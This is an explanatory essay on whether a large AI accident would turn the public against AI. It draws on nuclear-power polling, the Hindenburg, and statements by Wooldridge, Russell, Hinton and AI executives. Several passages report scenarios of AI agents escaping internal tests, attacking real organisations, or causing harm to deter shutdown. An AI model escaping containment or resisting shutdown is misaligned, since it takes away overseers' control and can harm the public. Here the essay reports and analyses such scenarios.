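# How many people fear an AI accident that turns the public against AI

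## What a "Chernobyl moment" for AI means

A "Chernobyl moment" for artificial intelligence (AI) is a large, visible AI accident that turns the public or governments against AI as a whole. The phrase refers to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Many people blame that disaster and the earlier accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for stopping the growth of nuclear power in much of the world. The discrediting fear is the worry, held by some AI researchers and executives, that a single disaster could destroy confidence in AI and stall it in the same way. Others use the phrase more loosely, for any AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, without predicting how the public would react.

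Just Security, a US law and policy site, published the essay *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* in early 2025. The essay argues that one disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could undermine public trust, prompt a wave of restrictive rules and leave the United States behind its competitors. Futurism's *Blast Radius*, an article on similar worries among technology leaders, describes the trigger as a highly visible tragedy that taints the entire field.

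### Four claims in one fear

The discrediting fear combines four claims:

1. A large AI accident will happen.
2. The public will blame AI as a whole, and not only the company or system at fault.
3. Support, investment or legal permission will then fall.
4. This would be a loss.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The public might blame one careless company, much as passengers blame an airline for a crash and go on flying. Or people might turn against AI in general while investors carry on, because the technology earns too much money or because governments think they need it for defence. Suppose someone puts 60% on the accident, 60% on general blame if the accident happens, and 60% on a fall in support if the blame follows. That person is committed to only about a 22% chance of the whole sequence. (One can still fear something at 22%, or at 2%. A fear is not a forecast.)

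People who expect the same accident and the same backlash can still disagree about whether a stall in AI development would be a loss, because they have different values. Just Security's essay says a stall would delay drug discovery, weaken economic growth and give China an opening to overtake the United States. But some people think advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future, and they may welcome the backlash. They could see the accident as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that leads people to act against a larger danger. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has mentioned Three Mile Island in this context.

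A stall could resemble an AI winter, the field's term for a long decline in funding for and interest in AI research. AI winters occurred in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, both after disappointment with how little the systems could do. No accident has caused one, which is one reason people compare AI to nuclear power instead.

### What happened to support for nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, poor maintenance, faulty equipment and operator errors caused one of the reactors at Three Mile Island to lose coolant, and part of the core melted. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimates that people nearby received far less radiation from the accident than they did in a year from natural and medical sources. Nobody died, but the state's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles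 to leave, and the authorities contradicted one another before and during the evacuation.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. It remains the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. Bisconti (2021) points out in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that the plant had no containment, the thick steel and concrete barrier that kept harmful quantities of radioactive material inside at Three Mile Island.

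On a simple reading, polls on nuclear power fit the analogy well. The share of Americans who told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979, days after Three Mile Island, and to 73% in June 1986, two months after Chernobyl.

Other polls complicate this. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed more than forty polls from the months after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the pollster Harris had found that supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points. Just afterwards the lead was 1 point, and by August it was back to 19. It disappeared for a time in the autumn, around when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and in January 1980 it was 12. The lead had regained a little under half of its initial loss within nine months.

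Opposition to local plants predated the accident. Harris found 56% against a plant in their own community in October 1978, and when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Much of the rise that Gallup found between 1976 and 1979 therefore probably came before the accident. Support for new reactors fell sharply after the accident, but opinion of their safety stayed about the same. Harris found that 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe in October 1978, and 67% did in the week after the accident.

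Support did fall over the longer term, though. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, slightly over half of Americans favoured building more plants between 1976 and 1979, and about 28% opposed it. By 1982–83 only about a third were in favour and more than half were against. Bisconti, a pollster who has long worked with the nuclear industry, thinks the accident had little to do with this. She says support did not drop until three years later, when the energy crisis had faded and people no longer saw a need for new plants. Her claim should be treated with some caution because of her industry ties, but the partial recovery in the Harris polls fits her timing.

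Accounts differ on how much Chernobyl changed American opinion of nuclear power. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's poll archive, reports that 62% opposed new plants after the disaster and calls this the first majority against them. But the congressional report had found a majority against them three years earlier. The sociologist Eugene Rosa has given conflicting accounts. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), he wrote that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. Yet IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported his view that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the earlier shift coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. The safest reading is that Chernobyl hardened opposition that was already the majority view.

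### What happened to reactor orders

Opinion is one thing and construction another. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a US government compilation, lists every American reactor order by year:

| Year | New orders | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
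| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 (Three Mile Island) | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1986 (Chernobyl) | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

The nuclear industry had almost stopped selling reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Orders had fallen from 42 to 2 in the previous five years, and by the end of 1978 utilities had cancelled 53 reactors, about 43% of all the cancellations up to 2003.

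*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nate Hultman, argues that other pressures together mattered more than the accident for new reactor orders. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut that growth to around 3%, but utilities kept building for the old rate. From 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more capacity than peak demand required, when they normally aimed for 15–20% more. Interest rates then peaked near 20%, which made it very expensive to finance a plant that took a decade to build and earned nothing until it opened. Companies had also begun some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, without a comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed plants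 under construction. Hultman and Koomey (2013) later made the same case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Others give the accident a much larger role. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. Just Security's essay cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were more than 90% less likely to build plants after Chernobyl than before it.

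The second comparison is between the years before and after 1986. Neither number separates the effects of the accidents from those of the oil shocks, interest rates and slower demand of the same period.

Three Mile Island did not cause the collapse in orders, because the collapse came first. The accident may still have prevented a recovery, but order figures can't settle that. It is also hard to separate economics from fear. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* put the average time needed to build a plant at about seven years in 1970 and twelve by the end of the decade, and blamed safety and environmental concerns for the difference. Public worry was therefore responsible for some of the rising cost well before any famous accident.

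The American figures can't show Chernobyl's effect, because by 1986 there were no reactor orders left to lose. The record abroad is mixed. Japan, for example, kept building reactors through the 1980s.

Nuclear power "stalled" in the sense that American utilities stopped ordering new reactors, but they finished and ran many of the plants they had already started. The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from 11% to 19%. The AI equivalent might be a freeze on new and larger systems while the existing ones stayed in use. The public's hostility to nuclear power also eventually faded. Bisconti Research (2026) finds 77% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy.

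### The Hindenburg

The other accident people cite in these arguments is the loss of the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen. It burst into flames while preparing to land in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Briefly's *Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster a real risk*, a digest of a *Guardian* article, reports that Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, considers airships a dead technology from then on.

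The rival explanation is that aeroplanes were already displacing airships. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939. Aeroplanes were faster and improving quickly, so airships might well have disappeared within a decade even if the Hindenburg had landed safely. But Britain gave up its airship programme after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, years before any aeroplane offered a passenger service across an ocean. An accident clearly could end an airship programme, but it is much less clear whether one accident ended the whole technology.

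Passengers could take aeroplanes instead of airships, and utilities could burn coal instead of using nuclear power. It is harder to say what a company or government would use instead of AI, which is a reason to doubt that a backlash would stall AI as easily.

### How to read the surveys

No known survey asks people about all four claims together. Pollsters and researchers have asked about parts of the fear, such as the chance of a catastrophe or support for slowing AI down, and their figures depend heavily on how they asked.

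Survey results depend on who was asked and who replied. A poll of the public and a survey of AI researchers measure different things, and "AI researchers" can mean anyone from people who have published conference papers to the staff of a few companies. The response rate matters too. For example, a survey might go to 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are worried about an accident. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 75 answers from each group, and the worried appear to be half of the field when they are a quarter of it. A low response rate makes this distortion possible but does not prove that it happened.

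A closed question offers fixed answers, while an open question lets people reply in their own words. Answers to closed questions are easy to count, but the questions can produce opinions that people barely hold. Harris's standard question was whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants, which gave them little room to express doubt. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that when two surveys after Three Mile Island rephrased the question, over a third of respondents were uncertain or neutral. Open questions pick up only what comes to mind, so someone who thinks an AI disaster quite likely may not mention it when a pollster asks for their biggest concern, because they thought of their job first.

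The wording of a poll question can change the results more than an accident does. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new reactors to a statement about safety, and found that opposition shifted by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. Most of the public backed a temporary halt until safety questions were answered, but most would also have accepted new licences under stricter standards.

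Whether people think an accident is possible, how likely they think it is, and how worried they are about it are three different questions. Resources for the Future reported that after Three Mile Island, 81% of Canadians said a similar accident was possible in Canada. In a poll of the Washington area, 20% thought a much worse accident "very likely" and another 32% "somewhat likely". Nationally, 12% of Americans said they were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. These polls covered different people and slightly different events, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. But the order makes sense, because fewer people will call an accident likely than possible, and those who call it likely may still expect it to happen to somebody else.

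## Warnings that an accident could destroy confidence in AI

No survey covers the whole fear that an accident could turn the public against AI, so the most direct evidence is what people have said and written. Five statements published between March 2025 and October 2026 come close to expressing this fear. Some of the speakers are named, and others are executives whom reporters kept anonymous.

### Just Security's essay

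Just Security published its essay on avoiding AI's Chernobyl moment on 10 March 2025, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists it among its work. That January, President Trump had asked his advisers for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. By March there were reports that his administration would dismantle the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluated advanced models, and the essay is partly a plea to keep the institute.

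Just Security describes two main routes to an accident. As programmers hand more of their work to AI, the resulting code may contain hidden flaws that hackers can exploit. Future systems may also surpass human experts in chemistry and biology, which would enable many more people to make bioweapons. Most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so a large incident would lead the public to demand heavy regulation. This would stall American AI development, which would help China and make other countries lose faith in America's lighter approach to AI rules. Those countries might then copy the European Union's or China's approach.

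The essay also cites the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany shut all 17 of its nuclear plants. Germany supports this argument better than the United States after Three Mile Island does, because Germany closed working plants.

The essay recommends light oversight: government testing of the most advanced models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and an agreed plan for who does what in a crisis. It appeals to people who dislike regulation by offering a few rules now as protection against many later. That argument suited the politics of early 2025, which makes it hard to tell from the essay how worried anyone was about a loss of confidence in AI. The White House had asked about American dominance, so someone worried mainly about people dying could have written the same thing.

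Earlier writers had compared AI to Chernobyl without predicting a loss of confidence. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley excerpted by CNAS, uses Chernobyl as an example of how simple safety measures can fail and cause a disaster while everyone is watching an arms race. In China Russia Report's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley explains why they consider the danger greatest in China. She first points to the country's optimism about AI, with about four in five Chinese people more hopeful than worried, compared with about 35% of Americans.

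This complicates Just Security's argument. If optimism makes accidents more likely, and a wary public makes a backlash more likely, the worst accident may well happen in the country least inclined to turn against AI. Americans might still turn against AI after a disaster in China, as Germans turned against nuclear power after Fukushima.

### Wooldridge's warning

Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who compared AI to the Hindenburg, gave his warning on the record to the *Guardian* in February 2026. Landymore quotes him at some length in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*.

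Wooldridge thinks the danger comes from commercial pressure. Technology companies are desperate to win customers, so they release AI tools before anyone fully understands what the tools can do or how they might fail. He calls this "the classic technology scenario", in which a very promising technology gets too little testing under pressure he describes as "unbearable". This part of his argument would apply to any promising product that companies were racing to sell.

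He doesn't explain why companies would take a risk that could ruin all of them, but a standard economic explanation is that the company that rushes keeps the profit, while the loss of confidence hurts every company. Suppose there are ten AI companies, and a collapse of confidence would cost each one $100 billion. One company can earn an extra $5 billion by skipping some tests, which raises the chance of a collapse by one percentage point. Its own expected loss is $1 billion, so it skips the tests. The ten companies together lose an expected $10 billion, twice what the one company gained. If this is roughly the situation, executives could sincerely fear a Chernobyl moment and still do things that make one more likely.

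Wooldridge imagines several accidents: a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-enabled hack, and a bad decision by an AI system that brings down a major company. They would probably not damage AI's reputation equally. Hackers would attract much of the blame for a hack. The collapse of a company would hurt its staff and shareholders most, and the public has seen companies fail for many other reasons.

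The faulty self-driving update is the most convincing of these scenarios because it could reach every car in a fleet on the same night and cause many failures at once. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so road deaths are spread over the year and rarely make national news. Even after a fleet-wide failure, people might blame the carmaker, or driverless cars in general, and go on using AI at work.

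According to Landymore, though, Wooldridge's main worry is the chatbots that people already use. They behave unpredictably, their safeguards are weak, and companies design them to seem human and to flatter the user. Landymore links this to cases in which long conversations fed a person's delusions and ended in stalking, suicide or murder. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated that more than half a million users a week have conversations that show signs of psychosis. Wooldridge thinks people should remember that these systems are "just glorified spreadsheets". He would prefer something like the computer in an early episode of *Star Trek*, which says in a flat voice that it has insufficient data.

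He is less clear about what would follow an accident. He told the *Guardian* that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and called a similar moment "a real risk" for AI. A real risk could mean 5% or 50%, and he gave no date. "Dead" also describes a much worse outcome than that of American nuclear power, which only stalled. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes, so the comparison is better evidence that AI's reputation could collapse suddenly than that AI would end.

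### The harm AI already does

One objection to these warnings is that AI already kills people and causes scandals, yet customers keep buying it. The blogger flyingpenguin makes this argument in an angry post, *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, which lists patients who died at home after an insurer's algorithm denied their claims, people killed by Tesla's driving software, police reports in which AI fabricated evidence, and chatbots that drove users towards suicide. These descriptions are the blogger's own, and the post gives no figures for how often such things happen or how much of the harm is AI's fault.

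The blogger argues that none of this has turned people against AI because AI harms people one at a time, in different places, and companies settle the cases quietly. The Hindenburg, by contrast, burned in front of reporters and cameras. On this view, Wooldridge is waiting for a single catastrophe when the real pattern is "thousands of distributed catastrophes" with no single image to represent them.

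In *With the rise of LLMs what should we really be concerned about*, an interview published by Elsevier, Wooldridge says that people overstate the existential threat from AI and understate the harms, including deaths, that it can already cause. The accusation that he ignores present harm is therefore unfair.

The post also supports his case about confidence more than it weakens it. If AI has kept its customers because its victims are scattered, a filmed disaster with many victims at once could have a different effect. But the blogger also describes Teslas burning with people trapped inside while horrified witnesses look on. If scenes like that haven't destroyed confidence in AI, an accident would have to be very large or very widely watched to do so.

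App downloads support the objection better. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, reported that hackers had used Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to steal a huge number of records on taxpayers, voters and civil servants from the Mexican government. At the end of that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it without certain limits. Within a day Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The publicity about Trump's order outweighed any damage the theft had done to Anthropic's reputation.

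Investors have been just as calm. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing includes "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. In September 2026 some Anthropic insiders warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) describes investors as largely unconcerned and says such talk is good for AI companies in the short term. However, these investors were reacting to a warning, and they might behave very differently after a week without banking or electricity.

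### AI bosses in private

In early March 2026 the *Economist* article *Accelerate like hell* reported, in a single sentence, that AI bosses privately "fret" about a Chernobyl moment, in which AI plays a part in "some sort of deadly or ruinous disaster". The article doesn't identify the bosses or give their number. It also doesn't mention the public turning against AI, so the bosses might have meant only the scale of the accident.

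The rest of the article gives a better idea of which accidents the journalists had in mind. Besides the Mexican theft, they describe a study in *Science* on companies that make DNA to order and check each order against a database of dangerous genes. Researchers from Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosafety group, showed that AI can redesign one of these genes to make a similar toxin while sharing no DNA with the original, so the check would miss it. They also proposed a fix.

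Like Wooldridge, the *Economist* blames the pressure companies face, but much of the pressure it describes comes from the American government. The Pentagon had threatened to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor because the company insisted on limits. The article argues that if cautious companies lose their business this way, only reckless ones will survive. Anthropic had just weakened its own policy on releasing potentially dangerous models, and now promised only that it would not be the first company to sell one.

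*Accelerate like hell* also describes worry about AI's harms as "rife" among the people who build it, and notes that hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But the letter concerned a dispute about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so an employee could have signed it without expecting an accident.

The reported fear grew as other outlets retold the story. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, added that the disaster would make AI "publicly toxic" and that technology leaders now saw it as only a matter of time. Neither idea is in the *Economist*'s sentence. Tangermann combined that sentence with Wooldridge's quotation about airships, which does concern public confidence, so his article reads as though the chief executives had said both things. His inference is natural, since most people associate Chernobyl with the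 backlash as well as the explosion.

### Researchers in China and the United States

In June 2026 Wired reported on a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with researchers from China and the United States. Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, names Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, among the participants. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who joined remotely, referred to Chernobyl.

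Casper told Wired that almost everyone in AI agrees that AI must not have its own Chernobyl moment. He didn't specify what sort of event he meant. Spider's Web takes the phrase to cover both the disaster and a lasting loss of public trust.

Casper's statement is the only one of the five about how many people in the field share the concern. But his "almost everyone" was an impression, not a count, and the view he attributed to them is very easy to agree with. Almost everyone in aviation thinks planes shouldn't crash, including people who consider a crash very unlikely and people who are sure that passengers would soon come back. Casper's remark is good evidence that researchers want to avoid a disaster, but little evidence of how many expect one or think it would discredit AI.

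### Planning for the first disaster

The Axios report of October 2026 gives the most detailed account of what executives expect. Its text, reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services or the internet, or even from power and water. It might begin with a criminal who finds an unexpected use for an available model, or with a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaping from a company's internal tests.

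The report predicts that an already wary public would turn further against AI and its leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Trump would share the blame because he has been reluctant to regulate. This prediction is close to the fear that an accident would fully discredit AI. The planners also assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly.

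The planners doubt that it would be easy to stop AI after a disaster, even if the public turned against it. Congress might not understand the technology well enough to act. Much of the economy now depends on building data centres and other AI infrastructure, so a sudden slowdown could do serious damage. Anyone can already download many capable models, and there is no legal way to recall those copies. According to the report, most security specialists think that only AI can protect people from attacks by such models.

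The planning is therefore mostly about politics. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress now because they expect no regulation to pass before a disaster and want a say in what passes after one. The proposals they face include a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Some in the industry also support a compulsory off switch for advanced systems.

Axios reports that "many" top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that "many" industry insiders expect one within six to twelve months. It gives no number for either group, so it is hard to tell how many people hold these expectations. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios but denied that it treats them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

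An exercise is weak evidence of fear, because people also rehearse for events they don't expect, as hospitals do for plane crashes. The six-to-twelve-month forecast is stronger evidence because it is a testable belief.

Other outlets made the story a little more dramatic. Axios had mentioned a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and treated the case as a sign of how much harm one person can do. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes the culprits as "rogue AI agents". Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* adds Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also quotes a dissenter, Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea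 "far-fetched".

The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN connects the Axios report with Geoffrey Hinton's prediction of an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. It notes that the executives worry partly about AI's reputation, while Hinton hopes the disaster would finally make world leaders pay attention.

### What public statements can show

Only Just Security's essay contains the whole discrediting fear. The others leave parts of it out, or leave them for the reader to supply:

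| Speaker | Will an accident happen? | Would people blame AI as a whole? | Would AI stall? | Would that be a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security, March 2025 | It may not be far off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge, February 2026 | "A real risk" | Yes, by analogy with airships | Yes, by the same analogy | Not stated |
| AI bosses in the *Economist*, March 2026 | They fear it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
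| Casper in Wired, June 2026 | It must not | Suggested by the comparison | Not stated | Not stated |
| Insiders in Axios, October 2026 | Many expect it within a year | Yes | Politicians would try, with difficulty | Not stated |

The table shows that some prominent people fear an accident that turns the public against AI, or something close to it. Wooldridge stated this fear under his own name, and the planning at AI companies strongly suggests that some executives take the risk of a backlash seriously.

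Counting articles would be a mistake because many of them share a source. Ya Libnan, Entrepreneur, Digital Trends, Tom's Hardware and UNIAN all repeat one Axios report, and Landymore, Tangermann and flyingpenguin all draw on one *Guardian* article. A search for the phrase "Chernobyl moment" would turn up many more copies.

There is also very little record of people who disagree, because newspapers report a professor's prediction of a Hindenburg-style disaster but rarely interview researchers who expect nothing much to happen. Notch's view is on record only because he was disputing something Amodei had said.

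The speakers also have their own reasons for giving these warnings. An executive who warns of a disaster sounds responsible and gains influence over the laws that might follow it. Others have reasons to keep quiet, such as a coming share sale or a wish to keep government contracts. It is therefore unclear whether public statements make the fear look more or less common than it is.

Finally, the speakers are a tiny and unusual part of the field. If "many" insiders meant fifty people, all of them researchers, and there were 20,000 AI researchers in total, their statements would show only that at least 0.25% of researchers expect a major incident within a year. The true share could be close to that or could be most of the field.

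## The view that only a disaster would bring regulation

Some people who expect a Chernobyl moment see it as a warning shot that, though terrible, might frighten governments into regulating AI before something much worse happens. A survey couldn't distinguish them from people who fear that an accident would discredit AI unless it asked whether a slowdown would be a loss.

The case for calling a disaster useful rests on comparing expected deaths. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and that a disaster with 100,000 deaths would scare governments into halving that chance. The disaster would prevent an expected 200 million deaths, two thousand times as many as it caused. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million expects only 8,000 deaths from it, so the same disaster would kill far more people than it could save. Calling a disaster useful therefore makes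 little sense without a fairly strong belief in existential risk.

### Russell's unnamed executive

The head of an AI company has said bluntly that only a disaster would bring regulation, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Russell told the story on a podcast in October 2025 and has repeated it since, but he refuses to name the executive.

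*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview by Whitworth from December 2025, gives a full version of this view. The executive described AI development as an arms race that no company can leave on its own. He said only governments could stop it, by regulating everyone at once, and he didn't expect them to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He therefore considered such a disaster "the best we can hope for". Russell added that without regulation a much bigger disaster would follow, by which he meant the end of humanity.

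In February 2026 Russell told the story again at a summit in New Delhi. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said one chief executive found the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate.

The two versions make different claims. In the December version, the executive thought regulation wouldn't come without a disaster, but governments might still do nothing after one. In the February version, he thought a disaster would bring regulation. Russell was talking to journalists and may well have meant the same thing both times. But the argument depends on the February claim, because if a disaster is necessary but not sufficient for regulation, it could kill a great many people without reducing the larger danger.

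The reason for the executive's gloom also changed, from competition between companies to the scenarios themselves. Russell returned to competition in remarks to the news agency AFP that same month. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as believing that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its boss. The article doesn't mention Chernobyl.

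This is one executive's private remark, reported by someone else. Russell did not name the executive, date the remark or quote it exactly in either interview, so there is no way to tell whether it was a considered forecast or a dark joke. Russell also campaigns for AI regulation, so the executive may have told him what he wanted to hear.

Readers could also overestimate how many CEOs have made the Chernobyl remark. Russell told NDTV that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. He attributes the Chernobyl remark to only one of them. That CEO could also be one of the anonymous bosses in the *Economist*, so adding him to their number could count him twice.

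Whitworth reports that he was worried about a Chernobyl-level event, even though he thought it the best realistic outcome. He may well have held both views, since a person can fear an event and still think the realistic alternatives are worse.

### What Russell wants

Russell's examples of such a disaster are a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down global communications, a war or civil conflict that AI starts by influencing people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. People might cause these using AI as a tool, or AI systems might cause them as a warning to anyone who tried to shut them down. Russell thinks each could kill thousands or millions of people and cost between several hundred billion and several trillion dollars. The upper end of that range would be far worse than Chernobyl.

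He doesn't want governments to wait for a disaster. In New Delhi he asked them to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm, as they do for nuclear power, where he puts the acceptable chance of a meltdown at one in ten million a year. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises his June 2026 *Guardian* article as a call for governments to introduce licensing before a catastrophe forces them to act. Companies would have to meet minimum safety standards before they built and released their most advanced systems.

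NDTV paraphrases Russell as saying that only a disaster could jolt world leaders into action. He probably doesn't fully believe this. He told AFP that he had come to New Delhi because it helps when governments understand the issue, and the trip would have little point if only a catastrophe could persuade them.

Russell would also welcome a slowdown in AI development that involved no deaths. He told Whitworth that the AI investment bubble had a 75% chance of bursting, and he hoped this might provide "a decade of respite" in which researchers could redirect the technology towards safe systems. He thinks a stall could be the most useful result of a crash, whereas Just Security's essay treats a stall as the main harm from an accident.

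### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more openly about the risks. In an interview that the *Guardian* published on 3 November 2026, he said when he expected the accident: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He added that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention".

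Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, explains that he was comparing the scale of the events, not predicting a nuclear accident. He gave two examples: an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes "a massive brownout" (a drop in supply short of a complete blackout), and a week-long failure of the financial system. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) describes the attack as the cause of the financial failure. Libero Quotidiano, an Italian newspaper, and the Hungarian site 444 (*14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, 2026) present the two events as separate possibilities, which would make the forecast easier to fulfil.

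Hinton thinks the world could recover from either. He seems to have in mind something milder than Russell's worst cases, although a long power cut would kill people. His forecast has a deadline, the end of 2027, which makes it more useful than Wooldridge's "real risk". But he didn't say how large the event must be. If hackers used AI to cut off one region's electricity for two days, his supporters and critics could disagree about whether it was a Chernobyl or an ordinary cyberattack.

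He compared the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real organisations, to Three Mile Island. The comparison works well as a metaphor for a warning, but it is poor evidence that a larger accident will follow within fourteen months, because Three Mile Island didn't make Chernobyl more likely and came seven years before it.

Hinton repeated the comparison later that month to Channel 4 News, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. This time he named the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We will get Chernobyl and maybe people will come to their senses then," he said. A Romanian report, *Catastrofă provocată de inteligența artificială. „Nașul AI” avertizează*, says he told the broadcaster he expects a major incident within six months to a year. Channel 4's written account doesn't include that forecast.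 If the Romanian report is right, he gave the same timeframe as the insiders in the Axios story, and he may simply have agreed with a prediction others had already made.

In both interviews Hinton is more certain about the accident than about the response. He says we "will" get Chernobyl, but it "may" be enough and "maybe" people will come to their senses. Russell's executive, at least in the February version, was confident about the response too.

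The *Guardian* also asked Hinton who would take notice. "World leaders other than Trump," he replied. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if the disaster comes by the end of 2027, as Hinton expects, the country with the leading AI companies will have a president he doesn't expect to take notice. Regulation would then depend on Congress overriding a veto, on American states, or on foreign governments whose markets the companies need.

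According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton wants AI regulated by something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. He accuses the big companies of wanting to sell first and let victims sue afterwards, the approach that failed with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects.

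Hinton and Russell disagree about the people who run these companies. Russell describes executives who would like to stop but can't. Hinton told the *Guardian* that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but don't care, because they would "rather have the money". After a disaster, executives who feel trapped might be relieved to accept strict rules, as long as their rivals had to follow them too. Those who mainly want the money would fight the rules, and they could afford many lobbyists.

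### Is a disaster necessary?

The word "only" is the weakest part of the argument, because some governments have regulated AI without a disaster. Bove notes that China and the European Union have taken a harder line than the United States or India. Russell himself says that Chinese companies must submit their systems to rigorous government testing, in rebutting the claim that America can't regulate because China doesn't. So the argument applies at most to the United States.

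Voters have already acted against AI without waiting for a disaster. Tom's Guide reports that 37 ballot measures to restrict the building of data centres have passed, against one that allows it to continue. These measures control where a company can put its computers, but they don't require anyone to test a model.

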